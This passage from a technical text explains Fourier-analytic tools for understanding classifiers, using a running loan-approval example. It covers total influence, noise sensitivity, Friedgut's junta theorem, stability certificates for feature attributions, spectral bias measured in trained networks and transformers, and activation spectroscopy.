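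The bound suits rules in which few features matter for any one applicant. Suppose a rule approves applicants who meet at least one of several conditions, each requiring at most w features. An approved applicant meets some condition in full, and changing a feature outside that condition can't undo the approval, so at most w single-feature flips can change the decision. Every flip that changes the decision connects an approved input with a refused one, so the total influence is at most 2w times the approval rate. For the loan rule, w is 2 and the approval rate is 3/8, which gives a bound of 3/2. The true value is 5/4. The bound doesn't depend on the number of conditions.

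The bound is too loose to be useful for the majority function, because majority's total influence grows with the number of features while its Fourier weight stays at about the same degrees. The total influence is about 0.8√n, which is 8 for 101 features and 80 for 10,000.

### Noise sensitivity

Noise sensitivity handles such rules better. Suppose that a clerk mistypes each answer on a random form independently with probability δ. The noise sensitivity NS_δ(g) is the probability that the decision changes. Each feature keeps its sign with probability 1 - δ and reverses it with probability δ, so the average product of a parity before and after the errors is (1 - 2δ)^|S|. Different parities still average to zero against each other, and therefore

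NS_δ(g) = ½ Σ (1 - (1 - 2δ)^|S|) ĝ(S)².

A 10% error rate changes 11.8% of the loan rule's decisions, about 20% of a large majority vote's, and almost exactly 50% of those made by the parity of thirty features. The parity's output after the errors is therefore no better than a random guess at its original decision.

Sets of 1/δ or more features lose most of their correlation. For them, (1 - 2δ)^|S| is at most e^-2, or about 0.135, so each contributes at least 43% of its weight to the noise sensitivity. Hence

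weight on sets of at least 1/δ features ≤ 2.313 · NS_δ(g).

An investigator who can query the model can test this directly, using about 26,500 pairs of forms to estimate the noise sensitivity to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. If a 10% error rate changes 2% of decisions in that sample, the true figure is at most 3%, and sets of ten or more features carry at most 7% of the weight. This holds for any kind of model and any number of features.

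### Decision trees and shallow circuits

For a decision tree, a direct argument gives a tighter bound than either of these. If we cut every path after k questions and output 0 wherever the cut removes the answer, the new function has degree at most k and differs from the original only on inputs that would have gone deeper. If the tree has s leaves, those inputs make up at most s/2^(k+1) of all inputs, because a random input reaches any given leaf deeper than k with probability at most 1/2^(k+1). The two functions differ by exactly 1 in absolute value on those inputs, so the same number bounds the weight above degree k. A tree with 64 leaves therefore has less than 1% of its weight above degree 12, even if its longest path asks 63 questions.

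Total influence gives a much weaker bound here. Flipping a feature can change the output only if the tree reads that feature, so the total influence I is at most the average number of features read, which is at most log₂ s for a tree with s leaves. With 64 leaves and ε = 0.01, the bound I/ε guarantees only that all but 1% of the Fourier weight lies at degree 600 or below.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved in 1993 that shallow circuits are also concentrated. Their circuits consist of "and", "or" and "not" gates, each with any number of inputs. If a circuit has s gates arranged in D layers, all but ε of its weight lies at or below degree

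(c · log(s/ε))^D,

where c is a constant. The proof fixes most of the features at random. According to Håstad's switching lemma, an "or of ands" with small conditions then usually shrinks to a shallow decision tree. A shallow tree can equally be written as an "and of ors", which merges with the layer above and removes one layer from the circuit. After enough rounds, only a shallow tree is left. Weight on a large set would have survived this process, since a large set keeps some of its features when most features are fixed, and would have shown up as weight that a shallow tree can't have.

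The theorem implies that a circuit with few layers needs exponentially many gates to compute a parity. It doesn't extend to neural networks, because their units compute thresholds. A network can compute the parity of n features with one hidden layer of n on/off units. The first unit turns on when at least one feature holds, the second when at least two hold, and so on, and the output adds the units' values with alternating signs.

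### Points systems and other threshold rules

A linear threshold rule gives each feature positive or negative points and approves if the total passes a cut-off. Majority is the simplest case. *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Harsha, Klivans and Meka, 2009) starts from the fact that these rules have total influence at most a constant times √n and noise sensitivity at most a constant times √δ.

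In a points system with n features, each feature always pushes the decision in the same direction, so its influence equals the absolute value of its single-feature coefficient. The squares of these coefficients sum to at most 1, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total influence is at most √n.

An argument by Peres turns this into a bound on noise sensitivity that doesn't depend on n. Suppose δ = 1/m and each feature is assigned at random to one of m blocks. Flipping one random block flips each feature independently with probability δ, as the clerk's errors do. If we treat each block as a single switch that flips all its features together, the rule is still a points system in the m switches, so its total influence is at most √m. A randomly chosen switch therefore changes the decision with probability at most √m/m = √δ.

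Combined with the tail bound, this shows that every points system is ε-concentrated up to degree 5.35/ε². For ε = 0.1, the bound is degree 535, which is trivial for a form with 500 questions because the degree can't exceed 500. Majority is equally concentrated up to degree 25. The block argument also covers a network whose first layer has s on/off units. Its output can change only if one of those units changes, so its noise sensitivity is at most s√δ, but the guaranteed degree is s² times larger. For ten units and ε = 0.1, it is 53,500. These theorems are too weak to predict the spectrum of a particular network ("What has been measured in trained networks" gives the measurements).

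A lender may also award points for combinations, such as a bonus for a guarantor and a house together. If no combination has more than d features, the result is a polynomial threshold function of degree d: the sign of a polynomial with that degree. Its own Fourier degree can be much higher, as majority shows. The Gotsman-Linial conjecture, in the form given in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), says that its total influence is at most a constant times d√n. The same paper quotes an earlier bound that grows roughly as n^0.9 when d = 2. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, brought the exponent down to 1/2 for every fixed d, apart from powers of log n:

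total influence ≤ √n · (log n)^(O(d log d)) · 2^(O(d² log d)).

The original conjecture also specified which rules attain the maximum. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026), in *The Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, note that Chapman refuted that part in 2018 and that the weaker bounds on the maximum were still open in April 2026.

Later that year, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an unreleased model. The collection includes a manuscript dated 25 September, "Average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions" (average sensitivity is another name for total influence). *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (2026) already cites it. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as family 127, but its title and place in the list don't show which bound it proves or whether Lean has checked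 the proof. The Lean check matters because Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found complete Lean certificates for only 42% of the collection's results, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Anyone who wants a stronger bound than Kane's would need to check the manuscript's own entry for the bound and whether Lean has verified it.

The block argument also works for polynomials, because grouping features into switches doesn't raise the degree. A bound of d√n would therefore imply a noise sensitivity of at most a constant times d√δ, and hence concentration up to a degree proportional to d²/ε².

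Chang and colleagues study the mean of the square root of the sensitivity, instead of the mean sensitivity itself, where sensitivity is the number of single-feature flips that change the decision at an input. This average explains why majority can have a large total influence and a modest noise sensitivity. In a vote of 101 features, 84% of inputs have sensitivity 0, and the 16% that are decided by a single vote have sensitivity 51. The mean sensitivity is 8.0, but the mean of its square root is only 1.13 and stays near that value however many voters there are. Noise sensitivity is at most a constant times √δ times the mean square root. Chang and colleagues prove that for threshold polynomials of fixed degree, the mean square root grows no faster than a power of log n.

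### Learning a concentrated function from examples

Linial, Mansour and Nisan also gave the standard learning method, the low-degree algorithm. It is the method already described for a known family of sets, with the family taken to be all sets of up to d features. For a function with values between -1 and +1 and degree at most d, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, state the number of examples as

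N = (2n^d/ε) · ln(2n^d/δ),

where ε is the mean squared error and δ now stands for the probability of failure. (Their "random queries" are random examples in the sense used here.)

With n = 100 features and d = 3, there are 166,751 sets of up to three features. For a mean squared error of 0.1 with 99% confidence, the formula gives 380 million examples, or 58 million if the actual number of sets replaces n^d. A single coefficient needs only a few thousand examples, but the errors on 166,751 coefficients add up. To keep the sum of the squared errors below 0.1, each estimate must be within 0.0008 of the true value.

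The algorithm's running time rises quickly with the degree. Although the tree with 64 leaves has at most 5% of its weight above degree 10, a hundred features have about 19 trillion sets of up to ten, so the algorithm can't list the coefficients in a reasonable time.

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili proved that the number of examples needs to grow only with the logarithm of n:

N = log(n/δ) · ε^(-d-1) · C^(d^(3/2) · √(log d)),

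where C is a constant. No method can avoid the logarithm. N examples of a yes/no rule give N bits, and distinguishing the n rules "approve if feature i holds" takes at least log₂ n bits.

Their algorithm differs from the old one only in setting small estimates to zero. This works because a bounded function of low degree can't have many medium-sized coefficients. The Bohnenblust-Hille inequality bounds the sum of |ĝ(S)|^(2d/(d+1)) by a number that depends on d but not on n. The exponent is below 2, so this is a stronger restriction than Parseval's identity. If every estimate is within η of the truth, the algorithm keeps only those of size at least η(1 + √(d+1)), which is 3η for degree 3. Few estimates are kept, and the errors on the rest no longer accumulate.

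The headline formula can't give a number for n = 100 because it leaves C unspecified. A more explicit version appears in *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023), which extends the method to features with more than two values. After thresholding, the mean squared error is at most

(e^5 · η² · d · B^(2d))^(1/(d+1)),

where B bounds the sum from the Bohnenblust-Hille inequality after raising it to the power (d+1)/(2d). The loan rule itself shows that B is at least 1.32 for degree 3, because (3/4)^(3/2) + 7 · (1/4)^(3/2) = 1.52. Using that minimum gives a lower limit on the number of examples for which this guarantee holds. The table again uses degree 3, error 0.1 and 99% confidence.

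| Features | Low-degree algorithm | With thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 million | at least 830 million |
| 1,000 | 81 billion | at least 1.2 billion |

At a hundred features, then, the logarithmic guarantee is worse than the low-degree algorithm's. Its advantage appears only with several hundred features, because it depends less on n but more heavily on ε and d. At degree 3, halving the error requires 16 times as many examples, compared with twice as many for the low-degree algorithm. The exponent of C grows from about 5 at degree 3 to 48 at degree 10.

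Both figures are for scores. Yes/no rules of exact degree 3 are far easier to recover because all their coefficients are multiples of 1/4, so any estimate with an error below 1/8 can be rounded to the correct value. With a hundred features, about 2,200 random examples are enough to recover the whole rule exactly. This method fails if the rule has even a small tail above degree 3, because the coefficients can then take other values.

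Thresholding reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation. The algorithm still has to estimate all 166,751 coefficients to find out which are large, and that number grows as n^d. A faster search requires either assuming that few features matter (see "Juntas: the cost of finding the few features that matter") or being able to choose the inputs.

### Friedgut's junta theorem

A hundred thousand small coefficients can predict a model well without explaining it to anyone. Friedgut's theorem, from 1998, gives a condition under which a few features are enough. If a yes/no rule has total influence I, then some junta on at most

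2^(C · I/ε)

features agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where C is a constant. The proof keeps every feature whose influence exceeds a threshold of about 2^(-C · I/ε). Sets of more than about I/ε features carry little weight because the total influence is small. On smaller sets, the hypercontractive inequality, which also drives the Kahn-Kalai-Linial theorem, shows that features below the threshold carry little weight as well.

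The exponential makes the theorem nearly useless for explanation. The loan rule has total influence 5/4. If an investigator measured that value on an unknown rule and asked for 95% agreement, I/ε would be 25. Even with C = 1, the theorem would only guarantee a junta on 33 million features, which doesn't narrow down a form with a hundred questions. A better proof can't remove the exponential in I. The tribes rule with 10,240 features has a total influence of only 7.4, but predicting it well requires a large share of those features. For bounded scores, the function by Dinur and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that even a very small high-degree tail doesn't guarantee a junta.

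Measuring each feature's influence can give a better guarantee than knowing only the total. The Fourier weight on sets that contain a discarded feature is at most the sum of the discarded features' influences, because each set's weight counts toward at least one of those influences. Averaging the rule over the discarded features and taking the sign gives a junta whose error rate is at most this sum. If the influences of 95 out of 100 features add up to 0.03, the other five predict at least 97% of decisions. Friedgut's theorem is needed only when the discarded influences are individually tiny but their sum is too large for this bound to be useful.

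### Stability certificates for attributions

Noise sensitivity averages over all inputs, while a user of an attribution usually has one input and one list of important features. Jin and colleagues ask how robust such a list is. In one of their examples, an image classifier labels a photograph "loggerhead sea turtle", and LIME picks out the parts that lead to this label. The label stays the same when only those parts are visible, but changes to "coral reef" when three more are uncovered.

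An explanation here is a set of features to keep, with the rest masked. It is hard-stable with radius r if unmasking any r or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. Jin and colleagues replace this with soft stability, which measures how often the prediction stays the same. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all sets of at most r masked features, including the empty set, that can be unmasked without changing the prediction.

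For the all-yes loan applicant, with features masked by setting them to "no", the explanation "income and guarantor" has a stability rate of 1, because adding the house doesn't change the decision. The explanation "income" alone leads to a refusal. Adding either of the other features changes the decision to approval, so its stability rate at radius 1 is 1/3.

The Stability Certification Algorithm estimates the stability rate by drawing random additions, running the model on each and reporting the fraction that preserve the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 runs are enough to estimate the rate of any model to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability, which requires that no addition change the prediction. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, they conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change it,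 which is a weaker claim than hard stability.

The difference can matter a great deal. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and keep a quarter of them, which leaves 147 to add. Suppose that one particular patch reverses the prediction whenever it is added and no other patch has any effect. Only 2% of the ways of adding up to three patches include it, so the stability rate at radius 3 is 98%, even though the explanation isn't hard-stable at radius 1. A high rate says that random additions are harmless, and it can hide a single decisive feature. ("Sufficient reasons: explaining one decision with a guarantee" covers explanations that rule this out.)

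The earlier method, MuS, gives hard-stability certificates, but for a smoothed model instead of the original. Smoothing keeps each unmasked feature with probability λ, masks the others, and averages the model's outputs over many such draws. Masking or unmasking one feature then changes the smoothed probability of any class by at most λ. The certified radius is the difference between the two highest class probabilities divided by 2λ, so it cannot exceed 1/(2λ). A radius of 2 requires λ to be at most 0.25. The model then receives, on average, no more than a quarter of the features the explanation keeps, and its accuracy falls considerably. In tests on three image classifiers and the language model RoBERTa, the sampling method gave informative stability rates at radii far beyond this limit. On images, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and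 all of them were more stable than random selections. On tweets, the methods showed similar stability.

#### What mild smoothing does to the spectrum

Sampling doesn't require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often makes explanations more stable, perhaps because it shifts coefficients from large sets of features to smaller ones. If masked features are coded as +1, smoothing replaces each x_i in a parity with (1 - λ) + λx_i. When the product is expanded, the parity on a set S keeps a fraction λ^|S| of its coefficient, and the rest goes to parities on smaller subsets of S. With λ = 0.75, a set of three features keeps 42% of its coefficient and a set of ten keeps 6%. The clerk's random errors also shrink the coefficients of large sets most, but they don't add anything to the coefficients of smaller sets.

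Smoothing has a simpler effect in the Möbius basis, where it multiplies the coefficient of each group T by λ^|T| and transfers no weight between groups. Jin and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the instability (1 minus the stability rate) of the form Q/γ, where Q is a sum of the sizes of Möbius coefficients and γ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary. Smoothing lowers the bound to λQ/γ.

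The proof has a gap because Q includes only groups made entirely of added features and omits those that combine added and kept features. For the explanation "income", the loan rule's coefficients on guarantor, house and the two together are all zero. Q is therefore zero, and the bound implies perfect stability when the true rate is 1/3. Including the mixed groups in Q corrects the bound. The factor λ still applies, since each of these groups also shrinks by at least that much.

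A more practical limitation is that the bound holds γ fixed, while smoothing usually moves scores closer to the boundary. With λ = 0.7, the approval score for "income and guarantor" falls from 1 to 0.49. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, this explanation leads to a refusal, but adding the house raises the score to 0.64 and leads to an approval. The stability rate therefore falls from 1 to 1/2.

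The evidence that smoothing helps is therefore mainly experimental. Jin and colleagues tested it on 200 images and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, averaging over 32 random masks for each prediction. Stability generally improved, most clearly for the convolutional networks ResNet18 and ResNet50. Among the transformers, RoBERTa gained more than the image model ViT. Jin and colleagues plot the gains as curves without numerical estimates, and each explanation in this test was a random quarter of the features, so it is still unclear how much smoothing helps LIME or SHAP explanations. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers than for the convolutional networks, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the random masking in transformer training.

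## What has been measured in trained networks

The theorems so far imply little about neural networks, so researchers have measured spectra and sensitivities directly. They have mostly studied untrained networks with random weights or small networks trained on bit strings, and much less often large pretrained models. A result about one kind of network need not hold for another, because training can add Fourier terms that a random network lacks, and language models learn from text rather than random bits.

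### Random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it computes a random function. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) derives the spectrum of this function for very wide, fully connected networks. The correlation between such a network's outputs on two inputs depends only on how many features the inputs share, so each Fourier coefficient is an independent normal variable with mean zero and a variance μ_k that depends only on the size k of its set. The expected weight at degree k is μ_k times the number of sets of that size. μ_k can be computed with a short sum, without running the network on all 2^n inputs.

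The result depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks on seven bits, with two hidden layers of 40 units, and rounded each output to yes or no. With ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, one function appeared in more than 10% of the draws, out of 2^128 possible functions. More than 80% of the expected Fourier weight was on the empty set, so a typical network was almost constant. With S-shaped "erf" units and large network weights, no function appeared twice.

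In networks with 32 layers of erf units and no bias terms, the coefficients of all odd-sized sets had equal variance, and those of even-sized sets were zero. Seven bits have 7 single features, 35 triples, 21 sets of five and one set of seven, so triples carried 55% of the expected weight and single features only 11%.

Yang and Salman proved that, for all these networks, the variance μ_k never rises from one odd size to the next, or from one even size to the next. This is a weak form of low-degree bias because larger sizes have more sets. With 128 features there are 341,376 triples, so each triple's variance could be a thousand times smaller than a single feature's and the triples would still carry more weight in total. Each degree's share of the weight also peaked at a particular depth and fell as further layers were added. Higher degrees peaked at greater depths. *Neural Redshift* (2024)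 takes a similar view, that the architecture biases a network toward a particular level of complexity and that ReLU units make this level low.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) estimated total influence for transformers, the design behind current language models, using 10,000 random strings, mostly of 20 bits. The estimates were divided by the number of bits, so that a parity scores 1 and a typical random function scores 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between -10 and 10, transformers scored far lower than LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time. With the much smaller starting weights used in practice, both designs scored low, and transformers scored somewhat lower.

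### Why long parities are hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced this preference to the way transformers combine information. Attention takes weighted averages over the whole string, so flipping one of n bits typically moves an average by about 1/n. To compute parity, a transformer must reverse its decision in response to every such shift. Layer normalisation can amplify these shifts by dividing a position's activations by their standard deviation when that is close to zero. But a slight change in the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero, and the amplification is lost.

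Their theorem measures this fragility. Add a tiny random vector to the parameters and take the mean squared change in the output. If the outputs are ±1 and the inputs are long, this change is at least about

total influence / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For a parity the ratio is 1, which is the change that would result if the output collapsed to zero everywhere. For a majority vote the ratio is about 0.8/√n and for the loan rule 5/(4n), so both tend to zero. A transformer that computes a long parity therefore occupies an isolated point among the possible settings of its weights, and training is unlikely to find it.

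The theorem takes the input length to infinity before the perturbation shrinks, so it doesn't give a length at which parities become hard. Hahn and Rofin also note that the effect disappears when the transformer can write intermediate results on a scratchpad. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that writes out a running count before it answers.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, moved from averages to individual inputs. They proved that a transformer with random weights, L layers and width D almost surely has at least

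N^((D-1)/(2L) - 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0 once the input length N is large enough. At long lengths, then, almost no setting of the weights computes a function that lacks such inputs, at least with a fixed margin of confidence. Parities lack them, but so does "approve if feature 1 holds", whose sensitivity is 1 everywhere. The loan rule escapes. An applicant with no income, guarantor or house has sensitivity 0, and one random form in eight describes such an applicant, however many irrelevant questions the form contains.

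This result excludes the simplest rule of degree 1 but allows majority, which has a much larger total influence, so it doesn't amount to a preference for low degree. It also doesn't describe inputs of ordinary length. With 12 layers and width 768, the exponent is about 27, and N^27 exceeds the number of possible strings for every N from 2 to 207, so the guarantee can't start to hold until N exceeds 207. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers reliably learned both the one-feature rule and majority at moderate lengths, with the correct sensitivities, but did not reliably learn parity.

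### Small networks trained on bits

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe et al., 2022) proposed that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours low-degree functions in both fully connected networks and transformers, and proved this for simple linear models. The hypothesis matters most when several functions fit the training data. If every applicant in the data has a house, x₂ and -x₂x₃ agree on all of them. A network with a low-degree bias will learn x₂, whatever the lender's policy is for applicants without a house.

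In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) measured how the bias toward low-degree terms develops during training. Their inputs had ten bits, so they could compute the network's exact spectrum after every pass through the training data by evaluating it on all 1,024 inputs. The target was a sum of five parities with equal coefficients, one of each size from 1 to 5. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 200 examples. Averaged over 125 training runs, the network learned the small parities first and put almost no weight on the largest ones. It also learned terms on pairs and triples of bits that weren't in the target, and its error at degrees 2 and 3 eventually began to rise again.

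When Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, the network recovered all five parities from the same number of examples, so the data were sufficient. An explanation of the network trained without the penalty must include the false pairs and triples, because the network computes them, even though they are not facts about the world that produced the data.

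The full penalty requires the outputs on all 2^n inputs at every training step, which is impractical beyond about 20 bits. Gorji and colleagues' alternative, HashWH, runs the network on a random, highly structured family of 2^b inputs instead. The transform of these outputs gives 2^b sums, each of which adds up the coefficients in one random "bucket" of feature sets. Penalising the sums pushes most buckets towards zero. Two large coefficients with opposite signs can cancel if they share a bucket, so the method draws new buckets at every step. On targets with 25 terms of degree up to 5 and with 25, 50 or 100 bits, HashWH predicted unseen inputs better than ordinary training at every sample size they tried. ("Recovering interactions by querying the model" uses similar buckets to search a spectrum.)

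Bhattamishra and colleagues tracked sensitivity, rather than the full spectrum, in transformers and LSTMs trained to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but once both had fitted the labels, the transformers computed functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did. The training data did not constrain the labels of the other trillion or so strings, so the difference reflects the architectures and their training rather than the data.

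#### Errors in the training inputs

Low sensitivity makes a model robust to errors in its inputs. If each feature flips with probability p, the decision changes with probability at most p times the total influence. For the loan rule and p = 10%, this bound is 12.5%, slightly above the actual probability of 11.8% given earlier. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) for evidence of this robustness in transformers, then ask what happens when the training inputs already contain errors.

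The most accurate way to predict the true decision from a form with errors is to multiply each coefficient ĝ(S) by (1 - 2p)^|S| and take the sign of the sum. For the loan rule, this gives the rule itself when the error rate is below about 35%. Between about 35% and 40%, it gives a different rule, "approve if all three features hold", whose total influence is 3/4 instead of 5/4. In that range, a network could achieve the best possible accuracy on forms with errors and still refuse two of the three kinds of applicant whom the lender approves.

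Peters and colleagues found this kind of failure when transformers learned random juntas. The transformers' accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible, but they had typically learned the wrong function. This failure doesn't show up on the usual test functions, because for parities, and for majorities of an odd number of features, the best predictor on noisy inputs is the target itself. On majorities of five features among 20 or 40, with 2,000 noisy examples, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. A researcher who tested only such functions would conclude that transformers can learn the correct function despite errors in their training inputs.

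### Staircases and sparse parities

A trained network can still compute a high-degree function. Abbe and colleagues described one route, the "staircase", in which a network uses lower-order terms to learn higher-order ones. Butler and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous term by one new feature.

A rough calculation shows why the steps help. If a hidden unit's output is a smooth function of w₁x₁ + ... + w_nx_n, with small weights, the coefficient of a parity x_S in that output is roughly a constant times the product of the weights in S. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, each of the three weights grows at a speed proportional to the product of the other two. With 100 features and starting weights of about 0.1, that product is about 0.01. If the target also contains x₁ and x₁x₂, w₁ grows quickly from the start. w₂ grows at a speed proportional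 to w₁, so it speeds up next, and w₃ follows once both are large.

The loan rule has a staircase, since all eight of its coefficients are nonzero. A parity of four features has none, because every coefficient on a smaller set is zero, but gradient descent can still learn it. According to *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that training slowly amplifies the right sparse solution through a "Fourier gap", with no visible progress until a sudden transition. In terms of the calculation above, the relevant weights receive a small but consistent push that the irrelevant ones don't. Accuracy stays at chance until these pushes add up enough to improve the predictions, so a network may have learned something even while its accuracy curve is flat.

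Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned a parity of 4 features among 40 bits. In some runs 2,500 examples were enough, but every run with 1,000 overfitted. With 30,000 examples, the transformers learned the parity even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the same training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new strings. The transformers failed on 5 features among 100 bits. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 features from 40 and about 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. Known lower bounds for gradient-based methods grow as a power of the number of bits, and that power increases with the number of relevant features.

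The results reversed on the parity of all 40 bits, which LSTMs learned easily and transformers struggled to learn. An LSTM that computes this parity has all its spectral weight on the set of all 40 features, which is the highest degree possible. Low-degree bias therefore varies with the design and the task. It is a reason to look at small sets first, but it does not put an upper limit on the degree of a trained network.

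### Sparse interactions in protein data

How much a low-degree bias harms a network depends on the functions it has to learn. Protein measurements are a rare case where the exact spectrum of a natural function is available. The Entacmaea dataset covers a fluorescent protein with two options at each of 13 positions, and it includes every combination.

Gorji and colleagues computed this spectrum and divided the weight on its 100 largest coefficients by degree.

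| Features in the set | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% |
| 2 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

Pairs of positions carry far more weight than single positions, so 13 separate scores, one per position, would miss most of the variation. Sets of three or more carry 9.6% of the weight, about two-thirds as much as the single positions. The spectrum also appears sparse, a property that *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) describes as common to several biological and physical functions.

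These percentages describe the protein, and a network trained on the data may have a different spectrum. The networks that Ferrere and colleagues trained on Entacmaea were approximated by terms of at most two features with a fidelity of 0.93. That is compatible with the protein's spectrum, but the two figures have different denominators, so comparing them can't show how much the networks simplified.

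Gorji and colleagues also tested which terms to drop to shorten the formula. They fitted a sparse Fourier expansion to training data, then removed either the terms of highest degree or those with the smallest coefficients. Removing the terms with the smallest coefficients gave better predictions on Entacmaea and on SGEMM, a dataset of computing times. For Entacmaea, this follows almost directly from Parseval's identity, because the data cover every combination equally. Gorji and colleagues point out that real data may not be uniform, in which case the identity doesn't guarantee this result. Where the result holds, an explanation should keep a large four-way term and drop a negligible single-feature one.

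HashWH, which favours sparse spectra regardless of degree, predicted held-out data better than ordinary networks and tree-based models at nearly all training sizes on the four datasets tested. The training sets were small, with at most 200 examples for Entacmaea and SGEMM and at most 2,000 for the other two datasets, both of proteins. The choice of bias matters most when there are so few examples, so the advantage could shrink with more data.

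### Activation spectroscopy

The studies above treat a network as a function of its inputs. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) apply the transform to the neurons inside the network in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. They record each neuron in a chosen layer as on or off, and treat the rest of the network, from that layer to one output score, as a function of those bits. A large coefficient on a set of neurons suggests that they jointly carry information that no single neuron would reveal.

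Most on/off patterns never occur when the network processes real inputs. Reing and colleagues set the function to zero on these patterns and compute coefficients from the others. The coefficients therefore depend on which patterns occur as well as on the network's output for them. If two neurons always agree and the output is always 1, setting the function to zero on the patterns where they disagree gives (1 + x₁x₂)/2, which has a pair coefficient of 1/2 even though the output never varies.

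Reing and colleagues give an example of such redundancy in which five neurons produce only four patterns. In all four, x₃ = x₄ = x₁x₂, x₅ is 1, and the output equals x₃. Of the 32 sets of neurons, eight have a coefficient of 1/8, including {3}, {1, 2} and the set of all five, and the other 24 have a coefficient of zero. An investigator can't tell from the spectrum alone whether the output depends on one neuron or on five. Reing and colleagues therefore modify the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, a standard search for large coefficients, so that it skips a neuron if the neurons already in the set make it redundant. This produces shorter descriptions, but choosing which neuron to keep is as arbitrary as choosing between duplicate boxes on a loan form.

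In a synthetic test with 4 relevant variables and 96 noise variables, activation spectroscopy used 1,000 samples to estimate influences with an error of 0.04 in total variation distance. The best attribution method in the comparison had an error of 0.25. The test favoured activation spectroscopy because accuracy was judged by influence, and the attribution methods aim to measure other quantities. With 50 samples, activation spectroscopy's error rose to 0.19, and it reliably found only the largest coefficients.

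In a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, increasing dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, led to smaller sets and more redundancy among neurons. This is plausible, since storing information in several places helps a network that may lose any neuron.

Reing and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it to recognise emotions in short texts. The search returned sets of up to four neurons from layer 10. They then switched these neurons off, or set them to their average value if they were already off, on 6,400 sentences. At least one such change altered the predicted emotion in 32.4% of cases. Without the corresponding figure for randomly chosen neurons, we can't tell whether the search found unusually important ones.

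The evidence for joint effects is more limited. Changing a whole group of neurons had a different effect from changing them individually in only 0.96% of the cases tested. In one of these, changing neuron 700 altered the prediction, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, because the changes cancelled. Such cases show that neurons in a pretrained model can interact.

### From small networks to a deployed model

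Exact spectra exist only for small inputs, so they provide little evidence that deployed models also have simple, low-degree spectra. Computing an exact spectrum for a 40-bit input would already take about a trillion runs of the network. Yang and Salman's formula covers 128 bits, but it describes an idealised network with random weights.

Sensitivity is easier to estimate for long inputs, but it gives much less information. Suppose a model classifies 200-word texts, and masking experiments give a total influence of 4. On Bhattamishra and colleagues' scale this is a score of 0.02, far below that of a random function. The bound from total influence would still allow 10% of the weight to lie above degree 40. An explanation using pairs and triples of words might work well, but the low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that.

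Attempts to carry the findings over to real text have had mixed results. Bhattamishra and colleagues extended their sensitivity measure to two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. Sensitivity again rose during training, as it had on bits. But the transformers did not end with consistently lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, and on versions of the bit tasks with strings of varying length, the two designs performed about equally well. (Later experiments on masked language-model inputs, described in "Recovering interactions by querying the model", provide more direct evidence about individual predictions.)

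An investigator who can query the deployed model can test it directly rather than infer its spectrum from other networks. The noise test described earlier puts an upper bound on its high-degree weight. For a masking function, the investigator can also fit an expansion in small sets and check how faithful it is on new masks.

Even a precise measurement of this kind averages over random inputs, so it can miss an input that someone chooses to get a particular outcome. Suppose a lender's model follows the loan rule on a form with 40 questions, except that it approves anyone who gives one particular combination of answers. Changing the output on a single input alters each Fourier coefficient by at most 2/2^40, so no practical estimate of the spectrum would reveal the exception. A sensitivity estimate based on 10,000 random forms and all their one-answer changes would have less than one chance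 in two million of including that combination.

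## Juntas: the cost of finding the few features that matter

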